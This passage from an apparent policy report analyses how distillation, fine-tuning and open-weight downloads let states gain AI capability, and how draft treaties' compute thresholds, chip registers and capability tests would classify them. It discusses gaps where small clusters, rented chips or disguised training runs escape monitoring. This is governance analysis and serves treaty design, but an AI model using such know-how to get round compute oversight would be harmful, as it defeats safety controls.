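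State C spends most of its money on the teacher model. Renting 16 H100s for 11 days to train the student model, at $3 an hour each, costs about $13,000. Buying 32 billion tokens at $15 per million, Moonshot's price for Kimi K3's output, costs $480,000, and the leading American models cost somewhat more. Some of those tokens would be questions, which are cheaper, but the answers would still cost far more than the training.

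The teacher also uses a lot of compute. If it has 100 billion active parameters (a guess, since developers of closed models rarely publish the number), generating 32 billion tokens takes 2 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^10, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is as much as State C uses for training. This computation runs in the releasing state's data centres, where it is a small part of the inference the company performs for all its customers.

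These sums cover one successful run. A real project also pays for failed attempts, people to select and check the answers, and any further training of the student model.

### Smaller projects in the Reuters review

Many distillation projects are much smaller than State C's. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B on these examples. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per example, one pass through the data takes about 9×10^18 FLOP, or less than half an hour on 16 H100s.

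Alibaba researchers described a more systematic method in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training small Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working together on a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to write such plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is economic because a team can pay for a difficult answer once and train on it repeatedly.

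An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which C4ISRNET published in July, covers military work. A People's Liberation Army unit in Beijing wanted help with sensitive source code but considered foreign models unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model meant to run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, researchers had Claude 3 Haiku write examples for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring.

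Each of these projects copied one skill from a teacher model, often a cheap or old one. They show that the technique is widespread and easy, but provide little evidence about whether a state could use it to approach the frontier across the full range of skills. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### How much of the teacher's ability transfers

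The US government says copies of American models are less capable than the originals. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign actors cannot reproduce the models' full capabilities and instead make similar ones to sell more cheaply, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he also said the copies only appear to match the originals and rest on "fragile foundations". Axios reports no measurements to support these claims.

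The technique gives some reason to agree with him. Both distillation losses are lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so training on the teacher's answers makes the student more like the teacher but doesn't reward it for going further. The student is also trained only on the answers that its developers thought to request. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of model development but can't copy a whole model, which would require the weights file.

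A student can improve further through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems with checkable answers and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. In an Oxford study, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues trained small open-weight models on the same mathematics questions, either by distillation from a stronger model or by reinforcement learning, and measured their average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for almost every model. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

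Distillation and reinforcement learning seem to have different effects. Distilled models solved more problems when given many attempts at each, while models trained by reinforcement learning more often succeeded on the first attempt. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the loss functions. Distillation heavily penalises a student model for assigning low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads probability over many approaches, including some that fail. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on those that work.

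This result supports a claim about the order of training, but it is only weak evidence about the frontier, including how much of Claude's ability a 32-billion-parameter student would acquire. The teacher in most runs had 14 billion parameters, and Javaheri and colleagues had enough compute to test the combination only on students with up to 3 billion, less than a tenth the size of State C's. All the tests were in mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer.

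If the finding holds for larger models, State C should add reinforcement learning, and its compute rises. Suppose it uses 50,000 practice problems, with 16 attempts at each, 10,000 tokens per attempt and ten passes through the set. The student writes 80 billion tokens and then trains on them, at two operations per parameter to write each token and six to train on it:

8 × 3.2×10^10 × 8×10^10 = 2×10^22 FLOP

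This is more than three times the computation of the distillation run, though still about a thousandth of State D's total. On 16 H100s it would take roughly nine weeks, if the chips reach 10 per cent of their peak when generating text and 40 per cent when training. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, but it shows that the better recipe requires more computation at home.

A teacher model's refusals may also limit what a student learns, which could explain why Kimi K3 failed on the Chrome flaws. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi considers this explanation but also quotes a user who has seen the same weakness in every open-weight model and thinks poor reasoning is the likelier cause. If refusals do limit transfer, a distilled model could score high overall and still be weak in the areas that most worry treaty negotiators. Training the model on its own attempts could later fill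 some of these gaps.

### Whether distillation explains the narrower gap

American officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official familiar with the July talks in Chengdu told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says China's advances depend on distillation "in significant part". Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation and credits its own innovations. China says American firms engage in similar practices.

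Toner, who has no model to sell, thinks distillation gives Chinese companies some benefit but is unlikely to be the only or primary factor in their progress. She adds that public information doesn't show how large its role is. Thezvi reaches a similar view of Kimi K3. He thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this clearly falls far short of explaining K3's performance. K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He thinks a model of that size might have performed about as well without distillation. He also judges K3's post-training to be closer to the American frontier than its pre-training, as one would expect if distillation had helped mainly with the later stages of training.

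Anthropic's counts are some evidence against the view that distillation is the main cause of progress. If it were, one would expect the heaviest user to have the strongest models. Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, became the strongest open-weight model. The comparison is rough, because K3 came out before the end of the period Anthropic counted, Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

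The effects of making distillation harder may be better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also a Reuters story, says that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026), a Hong Kong summary of the same story, the safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began to distil models from Google and Meta instead. These accounts, which come from unnamed people, suggest that distillation saves the companies a noticeable amount of time.

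The same sources treat chips as at least as important. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. The company therefore had other ways to improve while its distilled data ran short.

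Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. The calculations for State C only partly support this. Training all of Kimi K3's weights on 32 billion tokens would take about 2×10^22 FLOP, or roughly a day on the 560 H100s needed to hold the model during training. A company needs many more chips for pre-training and long reinforcement learning, and chip restrictions affect those stages most.

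### Why State C also needs an open-weight base

Every company in this dispute had already trained large models of its own. When Moonshot or Z.ai collects answers from Claude, it uses them to train a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens, and its engineers know how to do this. We therefore can't infer from their results what distillation would do for a state that has never pre-trained a model. Such a state needs an open-weight base model, because a student with random weights would have to learn language itself from the teacher's answers, and 32 billion tokens is about a thousandth of what State D uses.

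*K2-Think* (Killian, Li and Sun, 2025) describes an example from the United Arab Emirates, a reasoning model from a university in Abu Dhabi. The model is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its developers started from a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters, the same size as State C's student. They trained it on long written-out chains of reasoning and added methods that use more computation when the model answers. The paper reports that the model matches or beats much larger models, including gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and is strongest in mathematics.

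These are the developers' own results on public benchmarks, which tend to overstate the ability of open-weight models, and a good score in mathematics doesn't imply equal ability in other areas. The case still shows that a small state can build a respectable reasoning model on a foreign base. If Alibaba pre-trained that base on 18 trillion tokens, the inherited compute is about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, more than 500 times what State C uses for distillation.

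State C may be able to replace a foreign API more easily than it can replace the base model. If American companies cut off its access, it could run Kimi K3 as the teacher on its own hardware. At an estimated 2.6 billion tokens a day, the 64-chip cluster described earlier would generate 32 billion tokens in about 12 days. State C could train the student on the teacher's full token probabilities as well as its text, provided both models used the same tokenizer, and no foreign company would see the questions. However, the teacher would be a few months older than the best closed model, and Moonshot's licence would still apply.

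## What input indicators record

State A does no training, and States B and C finish theirs in less than two weeks on 16 chips. Whether a treaty's input indicators record any of this depends on where the thresholds are set and whose computing counts toward them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why treaty drafters prefer to regulate compute. Training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of power, governments can deny others access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Weights share only the last property, since a file's size can be measured. Satellites cannot detect a download, and no government can prevent others from copying a file that is already public.

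### The training limits

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would each require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and ban it above 10^27.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the strictest limits. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need to submit their code and data before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which under their draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

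These limits apply to training runs, but a tier rule could use them to assign each state to a tier based on the largest run on its territory, as in the table below. The second row for State C combines the longer exchanges and the reinforcement learning discussed earlier.

| State | Largest domestic run (FLOP) | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
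| A | 0 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| B | 3×10^20 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| C | 6×10^21 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| C, larger version | 8×10^22 | Needs approval | No duty | No duty |
| D | 2×10^25 | Banned | Banned | Needs a licence |

States A and B are far below every limit. State C's basic run is 40 per cent below the lowest limit. Its larger version needs approval under one draft but is below the cap on post-training. With a 32-billion-parameter student, that cap allows about 520 billion training tokens, sixteen times as many as State C's basic run uses.

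*A Narrow Path* also includes a licence that doesn't depend on FLOP. It applies to modifications that increase a model's capability, so it could cover State C and perhaps State B. But a regulator would have to test the model before and after the change, so the licence relies on a capability indicator.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the gap that State A represents. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these have public weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using such models but feasible to stop large modifications. The draft can allow this use because its purpose is to prevent more capable models, and in August 2025 existing ones did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They add that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty would need to control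 inference as well. The judgement about existing models needs regular review because open-weight models have become considerably more capable since August 2025.

### Registering clusters of chips

The MIRI draft also regulates hardware. States would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspection. A cluster is covered if its chips have more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of memory. It can consist of chips in one place, chips linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or chips that work together on one task. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

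*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but counts only computing speed. The difference matters for State A because Nvidia's H200 chip is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so 16 of them are exactly at the speed limit but far above the memory limit.

| State and task | Chips | Memory | Covered by the MIRI draft | Covered by the sister version |
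|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runs gpt-oss-120B | 1 H100 | 80 GB | No | No |
| A runs GLM-5.4 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | No | No |
| A runs Kimi K3 | 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | Yes | No |
| A runs Kimi K3 as a proper service | 64 H100s | 5,120 GB | Yes | Yes |
| B or C trains a 32-billion-parameter model | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | No | No |
| D trains from scratch in 90 days | 6,500 H100s | 520,000 GB | Yes | Yes |

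The cluster rule therefore covers State A, which trains nothing, if it runs a large enough model, such as Kimi K3, whose weights alone exceed the memory limit. The rule does not cover States B and C if they train a smaller model. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent developers from splitting a forbidden training run among small clusters, so covering State A is probably a side effect.

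It is also fragile. GLM-5.4 takes up only 750 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and Z.ai says the model matches much larger ones. If other developers also learn to fit more capability into less memory, State A could stay near the frontier without a covered cluster. Its register would then list no clusters, just like the register of a state with no AI.

A treaty body would find it hard to check small clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s' worth of chips, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the building. A facility with 100 H100s' worth fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses the same sort of air conditioning as a shop or office. In the one test the paper cites, software for spotting data centres in satellite images missed all four facilities below 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000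 H100s draw. State A's 64-chip service would therefore appear in the register only if State A declared it or an investigator followed the sales records.

Sales records would help, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. For most of the rest, it knows only that they are in China or belong to smaller or unknown owners. Even chips traced to an owner don't always have a known location.

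If State A rented its cluster, the register would list the chips under State E. Cloud companies' billing records could correct this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that each provider sees only its own customers. A state that rented from five companies might look like five small customers unless the providers shared their records.

### Counting fine-tuning as a share of the original run

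Several lawmakers and researchers have tried to adapt training thresholds to models that start from other models. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine a developer who trains a model to just below a threshold, then keeps training it and calls the extra work fine-tuning. They would add fine-tuning compute to the total only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because fine-tuning is very common and usually changes a model only slightly. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

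They derive this figure from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how a model's loss falls as training compute rises. The loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so an improvement of 2 per cent is large enough to be fairly sure that the model has really got better. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, the compute has to grow by a factor of:

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

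The European Commission uses a larger share for a related purpose. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. Suppose State B's model has 50 billion active parameters and was originally trained on 30 trillion tokens. State C starts from the Qwen2.5 base described earlier.

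| State | Original run (FLOP) | State's own training (FLOP) | Share | 15% of the original | One third of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9×10^24 | 3×10^20 | 0.003% | 1.4×10^24 | 3×10^24 |
| C | 3.5×10^24 | 6×10^21 | 0.2% | 5×10^23 | 1.2×10^24 |
| C, larger version | 3.5×10^24 | 8×10^22 | 2.3% | 5×10^23 | 1.2×10^24 |

Neither rule comes close to covering State B or C. To reach 15 per cent, State B would have to fine-tune on 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 1 billion, which would be much more like pre-training. State A's share is zero.

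Even with a lower percentage, loss may be the wrong measure for State C, because it averages over ordinary text, most of which has little to do with the skills State C wants to copy. A student model could become much better at mathematics or coding with hardly any change in this average. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks for between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the cost of pre-training, a range that includes State C's basic run.

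A percentage threshold also allows more fine-tuning as the original model's training compute grows. If someone published a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a state could use up to 1.5×10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it before the 15 per cent rule applied, and 3.3×10^25 before the one-third rule did. The first amount is three quarters of State D's whole run, and the second is well above it. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a fixed cap on post-training.

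The European rule also depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. When a company can't learn or estimate this, the guidelines substitute one third of a legal threshold, which for a general-purpose model without systemic risk is one third of 10^23, or 3.3×10^22. The larger version of State C's run would exceed that figure. State C would become a provider if Alibaba had kept the details of its base model secret, but it isn't one because Alibaba published them.

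California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed fine-tuning limit of 3×10^25 FLOP, but only for models that had already taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The fine-tuning limit was higher than the compute used in State D's whole run. But as Pistillo and Villalobos note, the bill's category of "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model. The bill therefore provided for State A's kind of situation, which the percentage rules leave out, although State A's gpt-oss-120B is too small to have qualified.

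### Allowing for distillation

For distillation and other ways of reusing models, Pistillo and Villalobos offer two options, one of which is to lower the threshold about tenfold, because they estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. Their evidence includes student models with a tenth of the teacher's compute and game-playing agents that learned from a teacher in about a tenth of the usual steps. They caution that few of these experiments were designed to measure the savings in compute.

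They apply this option to American and European law, where it would lower the thresholds to 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. State C would still be far below both. In the MIRI draft, it would lower the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, and State C would need approval for its basic run. State B would still be under the threshold if its fine-tuning counted as reuse. State A would also be under it, because its compute count is zero and a tenfold allowance doesn't change that.

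Lowering the threshold makes it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations under favourable conditions. At that rate, the same chips would perform 10^21 in about 18 hours. A state would not have to declare those chips, and inspectors would have less than a day to notice the run.

A tenfold allowance is also much too small for State C, which saves compute both by learning from a teacher and by starting from a pre-trained base model. Making that base model took more than 500 times as much compute as State C's own run. An allowance that large would place State C at the top of the scale, but it would do the same to a university that fine-tuned the same model for a term project.

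The other option is to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. This would cover State C if it used a leading American model. It would also cover the Shanghai researchers' half-hour run on answers from OpenAI's o1, if o1 was above the threshold. It would not cover State A, even if State A ran the same teacher itself, because State A has no student. A state that used Kimi K3 to train a small model could therefore have more duties than one that used Kimi K3 directly.

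New York briefly had a similar rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, distillation meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. State C spends about half a million dollars, nearly all of it on the teacher's answers, so the act would not have covered its model even if the teacher qualified.

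Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the clause from the final law, together with the cost threshold. The legislature finished passing the amendment in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White. A model now qualifies by its training compute, and the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold may be a sensible way to spare small companies, but it doesn't help to classify states, because a ministry that distils a model for its own use may have no revenue.

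Treaty drafters could more easily adopt the approach in European law. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that a model's cumulative training compute includes the generation of synthetic data, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out. The answers that State C buys are arguably synthetic data. Generating them takes about 6×10^21 FLOP in the teacher's data centre, according to the earlier estimate, so counting them doubles State C's total to 1.2×10^22 and puts it over the MIRI monitoring threshold. This method adds only the computing done for State C. It requires just the number of tokens, which State C knows, and the teacher's active parameter count, which the company that runs the teacher may not disclose.

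### Adding the whole upstream run

A treaty could go further and add all of a state's inherited compute to its own training compute, which would give State A a total above zero.

| State | Own training (FLOP) | Inherited compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, running gpt-oss-120B | 0 | 5×10^24 | 5×10^24 |
| B | 3×10^20 | 9×10^24 | 9×10^24 |
| C, counting the base model only | 6×10^21 | 3.5×10^24 | 3.5×10^24 |
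| C, also counting a teacher trained with 10^26 | 6×10^21 | 1.04×10^26 | 1.04×10^26 |
| D | 2×10^25 | 0 | 2×10^25 |

All four states are now above 10^24 FLOP, which seems closer to what their models can do. But a state needs only one H100 to run gpt-oss-120B, and almost every state has one somewhere. If the boundary between two tiers were at 10^24, nearly every state would have moved into the upper tier when OpenAI published the weights, and the boundary would no longer distinguish between them. The treaty body would have inspection duties in nearly 200 countries, most of which had done nothing beyond not preventing someone from downloading the weights.

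The treaty could require a minimum amount of use before counting a model's training compute toward a state's total. For example, it could count only models that a government runs, or those running on more than a certain number of chips. This would be a reasonable repair, but the treaty would then distinguish states mainly by how much they use models, because training compute would add the same 5×10^24 FLOP to every state that ran gpt-oss-120B, whether the model served one office or the whole population.

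State C's two rows give it either the lowest total in the table or the highest, depending on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Leaving it out ignores the source of much of what the student learned. Counting all of it treats 16 million answers as though they were the complete model, although distillation transfers only part of a teacher's ability. There is no obvious fraction in between. Assigning the teacher's compute in proportion to the share of its answers that went to State C would measure State C's share of the teacher's usage, not how much its student learned.

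The figure for the teacher is also a guess. Scher and colleagues say they have confident estimates for only some notable models because public data is lacking. If the developer of an open-weight model states how many tokens it used, anyone can estimate the training compute from that number and the model's size. For Kimi K3, 30 trillion tokens would give about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, and twice as many would double that. Outsiders usually know neither the size nor the token count of a closed teacher. If State C doesn't know the teacher's compute, it can't declare it, and the company that does know may be in a state outside the treaty.

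Counting inherited compute also gives old and new training equal weight. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the rate cited earlier, then a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years ago could be matched today with about 1.25×10^24 FLOP. A state running an old, inefficient model could therefore rank above a state running a better one. The treaty could discount older compute, but researchers estimate that discount from model performance. The corrected indicator would therefore depend on capability tests, and using those tests directly might be simpler.

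### The Montreal comparison

Another treaty has had to assign responsibility for something that one country makes and another uses. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It defines a state's consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Protocol uses the result to place states in something like tiers. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person per year could delay their cuts by ten years.

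The formula seems to work for a state that imports a model, but not for one that exports it. Suppose a state trains a model with 5×10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and State A downloads them. The download counts as an import for State A, so its consumption is 5×10^24 FLOP. It counts as an export for the releasing state, whose consumption is therefore 5×10^24 − 5×10^24, or zero, although it still has the model and could run it tomorrow. If a second state downloads the weights, the releasing state's consumption falls to −5×10^24 FLOP.

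Subtracting exports makes sense for chemicals because a tonne that leaves the country can't also be used at home. Across all states, exports and imports cancel out, so total consumption equals world production. But a state that exports model weights keeps its own copy, and a hundred states can each import the whole of a model that one company trained once. The formula would also give a state with a dangerous model an incentive to publish the weights, because doing so could lower its tier.

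Without the subtraction, the formula is production plus imports, which is the same as full inherited compute and has the same problems. It would also need a record of imports. Chemicals pass through ports with customs papers, but a copy of gpt-oss-120B can reach State A without them, from a server in a third country or on a drive in someone's luggage.

The Montreal formula is a poor way to assign models to states, but it works well for chips, as it does for chemicals, because a chip that leaves one state for another is no longer available to the first. A treaty body could therefore calculate each state's stock of chips from production, imports and exports. The MIRI draft already includes the measures needed to do this. It would have inspectors monitor factories and observe transfers, and it would count a broken chip as working until they certify that it has been destroyed.

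### What input indicators still measure

A state's stock of chips is a fairly good indicator of whether it could train a new frontier model. State D needs about 6,500 H100s, which cost roughly $200 million, to finish its training run in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. States A, B and C can download a new model within hours of its release, but they can't produce the next one unless they buy or rent the chips.

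Input indicators also give advance warning. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they use compute as an "available proxy". A treaty body can see a data centre under construction months before the centre produces a model, while there may still be time to prevent the training run. Test scores are available only after the model exists and, for an open-weight model, perhaps after thousands of people have copied it.

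The indicators are more reliable for larger projects. State D's 6,500 chips are fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can usually find, so a treaty body would need declarations and sales records to be confident about a run of that size. A cluster of 100,000 chips is much harder to hide, though *How to Catch a GPU* says that facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 could escape notice if a state tried to conceal them. Companies at the frontier need clusters near or above 100,000 chips, so the indicators work best for the states that advance the frontier.

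Fixed thresholds would gradually lose this advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in less than three years a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to match State D's model and stay within the strictest ban. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict both training and research on better algorithms. A treaty that didn't restrict this research would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and more and more of the projects it covered would be too small to detect.

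Chip counts also measure the scale at which a state can run a model, whoever trained it. Two of the drafts would capture this scale by requiring licences for data centres above a set computing speed. The threshold is 10^17 operations a second (roughly 100 H100s) in *A Narrow Path* and 10^18 (roughly 1,000 H100s) in Aguirre's draft. State A's single 64-chip cluster is below both thresholds. If State A expanded its service to 100 such clusters in one data centre, it would have 6,400 chips and need a licence under either draft.

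State D needs almost exactly as many chips for its training run, so the two states would look the same in a chip register. Treating them the same may be right if the treaty is meant to cover what states could do. If it is meant to cover what they are doing, it would have to monitor how they use the chips.

Monitoring can distinguish training from inference to some extent. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could limit the connections in a data centre whose operator claims only to run models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, in data centres that cooperated, software identified training workloads with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise a training run. Counters built into the chips could give better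 evidence, but developing them would take between 18 months and four years, and installing them in enough data centres would take another four years.

Even good monitoring would reveal little about the model. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. Inspectors could confirm that all of State A's chips were doing inference and still not know whether those chips were running Kimi K3 or the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

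## What capability indicators record

Testing can distinguish Kimi K3 from Kimi K3.1 Pro even when both run on the same chips. Because test scores describe models rather than states, a treaty that sorts states by capability needs both a way to measure models and a rule for assigning them to states.

### Building the indicator

The treaty body would first have to choose which models to test. A state's best model is the obvious choice, but nobody knows which one that is until the tests are done, and picking the winner introduces a bias. Suppose a state has ten models that all deserve a score of 150, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be:

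150 + 1.54 × 3 = 154.6

If a treaty body records the highest score among a state's models, states with more models will tend to score higher by chance. For example, if every model would average 150 over repeated tests, a state with one model would average 150, while a state with several would average more. The treaty body could remove this bias by retesting the top-scoring model on new questions and keeping only the second score. It would also need access to models that companies have not released, because otherwise a state could lower its tier by keeping its best model private.

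The choice of tests can determine the tier. Kimi K3 got through about half of a simulated network attack but could not turn any of the Chrome flaws into a working attack, so it might meet a threshold based on the first test but would not meet one based on the second. A general capability index would hardly change when State B's health ministry taught a model the national treatment guidelines, which seems right because better medical advice does not justify heavier duties.

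Evaluators must also decide how hard to try. Kimi K3's chance of completing the network attack rises from about 10 per cent in one attempt to 90 per cent in 22. A rule that refers to models "able to complete the attack" is too vague unless it specifies a number of attempts and a limit on tokens. Evaluators can raise the score further by giving the model better tools, removing its refusals or fine-tuning it for the task. If they try less hard than a determined attacker would, the score will be too low.

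The number of attempts allowed also affects how a distilled model compares with others. Distilled models seem to gain more from repeated attempts than models trained by reinforcement learning, so State C's student model might outrank a reinforcement-trained rival when both get many attempts but fall behind it when both get only a few.

Finally, the treaty needs a threshold between tiers, and a fixed score works only as long as the test stays the same. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in June, but no open-weight model scored above 32 on the version of the index that replaced it in October. If a treaty had set its threshold at 50 on that index, State A would have entered the upper tier in June and left it in October while running the same model. The treaty could specify one version of the index permanently, but developers would then have years to train on its questions.

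### Linking a model to a state

A treaty could assign a model to the state where it was made, where its weights are held, or where it is used. None of the treaty drafts discussed so far specifies which of these links a tier rule should use. The table applies each link to the four states.

| State | Made there | Held there | Used there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The downloaded model | The downloaded model |
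| B | The fine-tuned version, if that counts as a new model | The original and the fine-tuned version | The fine-tuned version |
| C | The student | The base model and the student | The student, and the teacher while C's account is open |
| D | Its own model | Its own model | Its own model |

The first link leaves State A out, as domestic training compute does, but it treats State C very differently. It credits State C with its student's whole score, including the part that comes from Alibaba's pre-training run, even though State C supplied only a tiny fraction of the compute behind the student. State B might be credited with the whole score of a strong foreign model after 13 hours of training on 16 chips.

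An indicator based on holding the weights would count State A, but the weights are only usable with enough chips to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 TB and fit on a single hard drive, so a treaty would have to require that the holder also has those chips. Renting distorts this measure, as it does chip counts. If State A runs its copy in State E's data centre, the indicator attributes the capability to State E. A small country with many foreign-owned data centres could end up in the top tier without a capable model of its own.

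If the treaty linked models to states by use, it would assign the rented copy to State A. It would also assign leading American companies' models to almost every state whose residents can open an API account with them. State C would have the teacher model's score while it was collecting that model's answers, then drop to the student model's score when the company closed State C's account. The treaty could set a minimum amount of use, but applying it would require records from the companies that serve the models.

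The treaty body can download Kimi K3 and test its own copy, as CAISI does with Chinese models, without State A's cooperation. The score would not show whether State A has the model, which is harder to establish. States B and C have private versions, so the treaty body would need their cooperation even to get a score.

### How soon every state crosses a fixed line

Suppose the frontier's score rises steadily by g points a year from its present value F₀, and the open-weight baseline follows the same path L years later. At time t the two scores are:

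frontier = F₀ + g·t

baseline = F₀ + g·(t − L)

If the treaty sets its line h points above today's frontier, the frontier reaches the line after h/g years and the baseline reaches it L years later. If the line is set at today's frontier, h is zero, and every state able to run the best open-weight model crosses it after the lag L, which is roughly four to eight months on most of the estimates given earlier.

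Raising the capability threshold delays the leading states and everyone else equally, so the gap between them stays at four to eight months. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general index. At that rate, the leading states would cross a threshold 14 points above today's frontier in a year, and everyone else would cross it in 16 to 20 months.

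The overcount could be very large. Suppose two states train frontier models and 100, including those two, own or rent enough chips to run the best open-weight model. If the treaty counts models that a state holds, the upper tier could grow from two members to 100 within eight months, and most of the 98 new members would have trained nothing. If each member receives two inspections a year, the treaty body's annual inspections would rise from 4 to 200. The larger tier may suit a treaty about misuse, because all 100 states can now do what only two could do before, but not one about advancing the frontier.

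Even if the treaty body raised the threshold to the current frontier once a year, the baseline would pass it before the next revision, and the upper tier would include every capable holder for the rest of the year.

| Lag of open-weight models | Gap at 14 points a year | Part of each year with the baseline above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 points | 8 months |
| 6 months | 7 points | 6 months |
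| 8 months | 9.3 points | 4 months |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 3 months |

The last row is included because Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports in late November that chip restrictions and stronger defences against distillation could widen the Chinese models' lag to nine months. Even with a nine-month lag, the treaty body would have to revise its line more than once a year.

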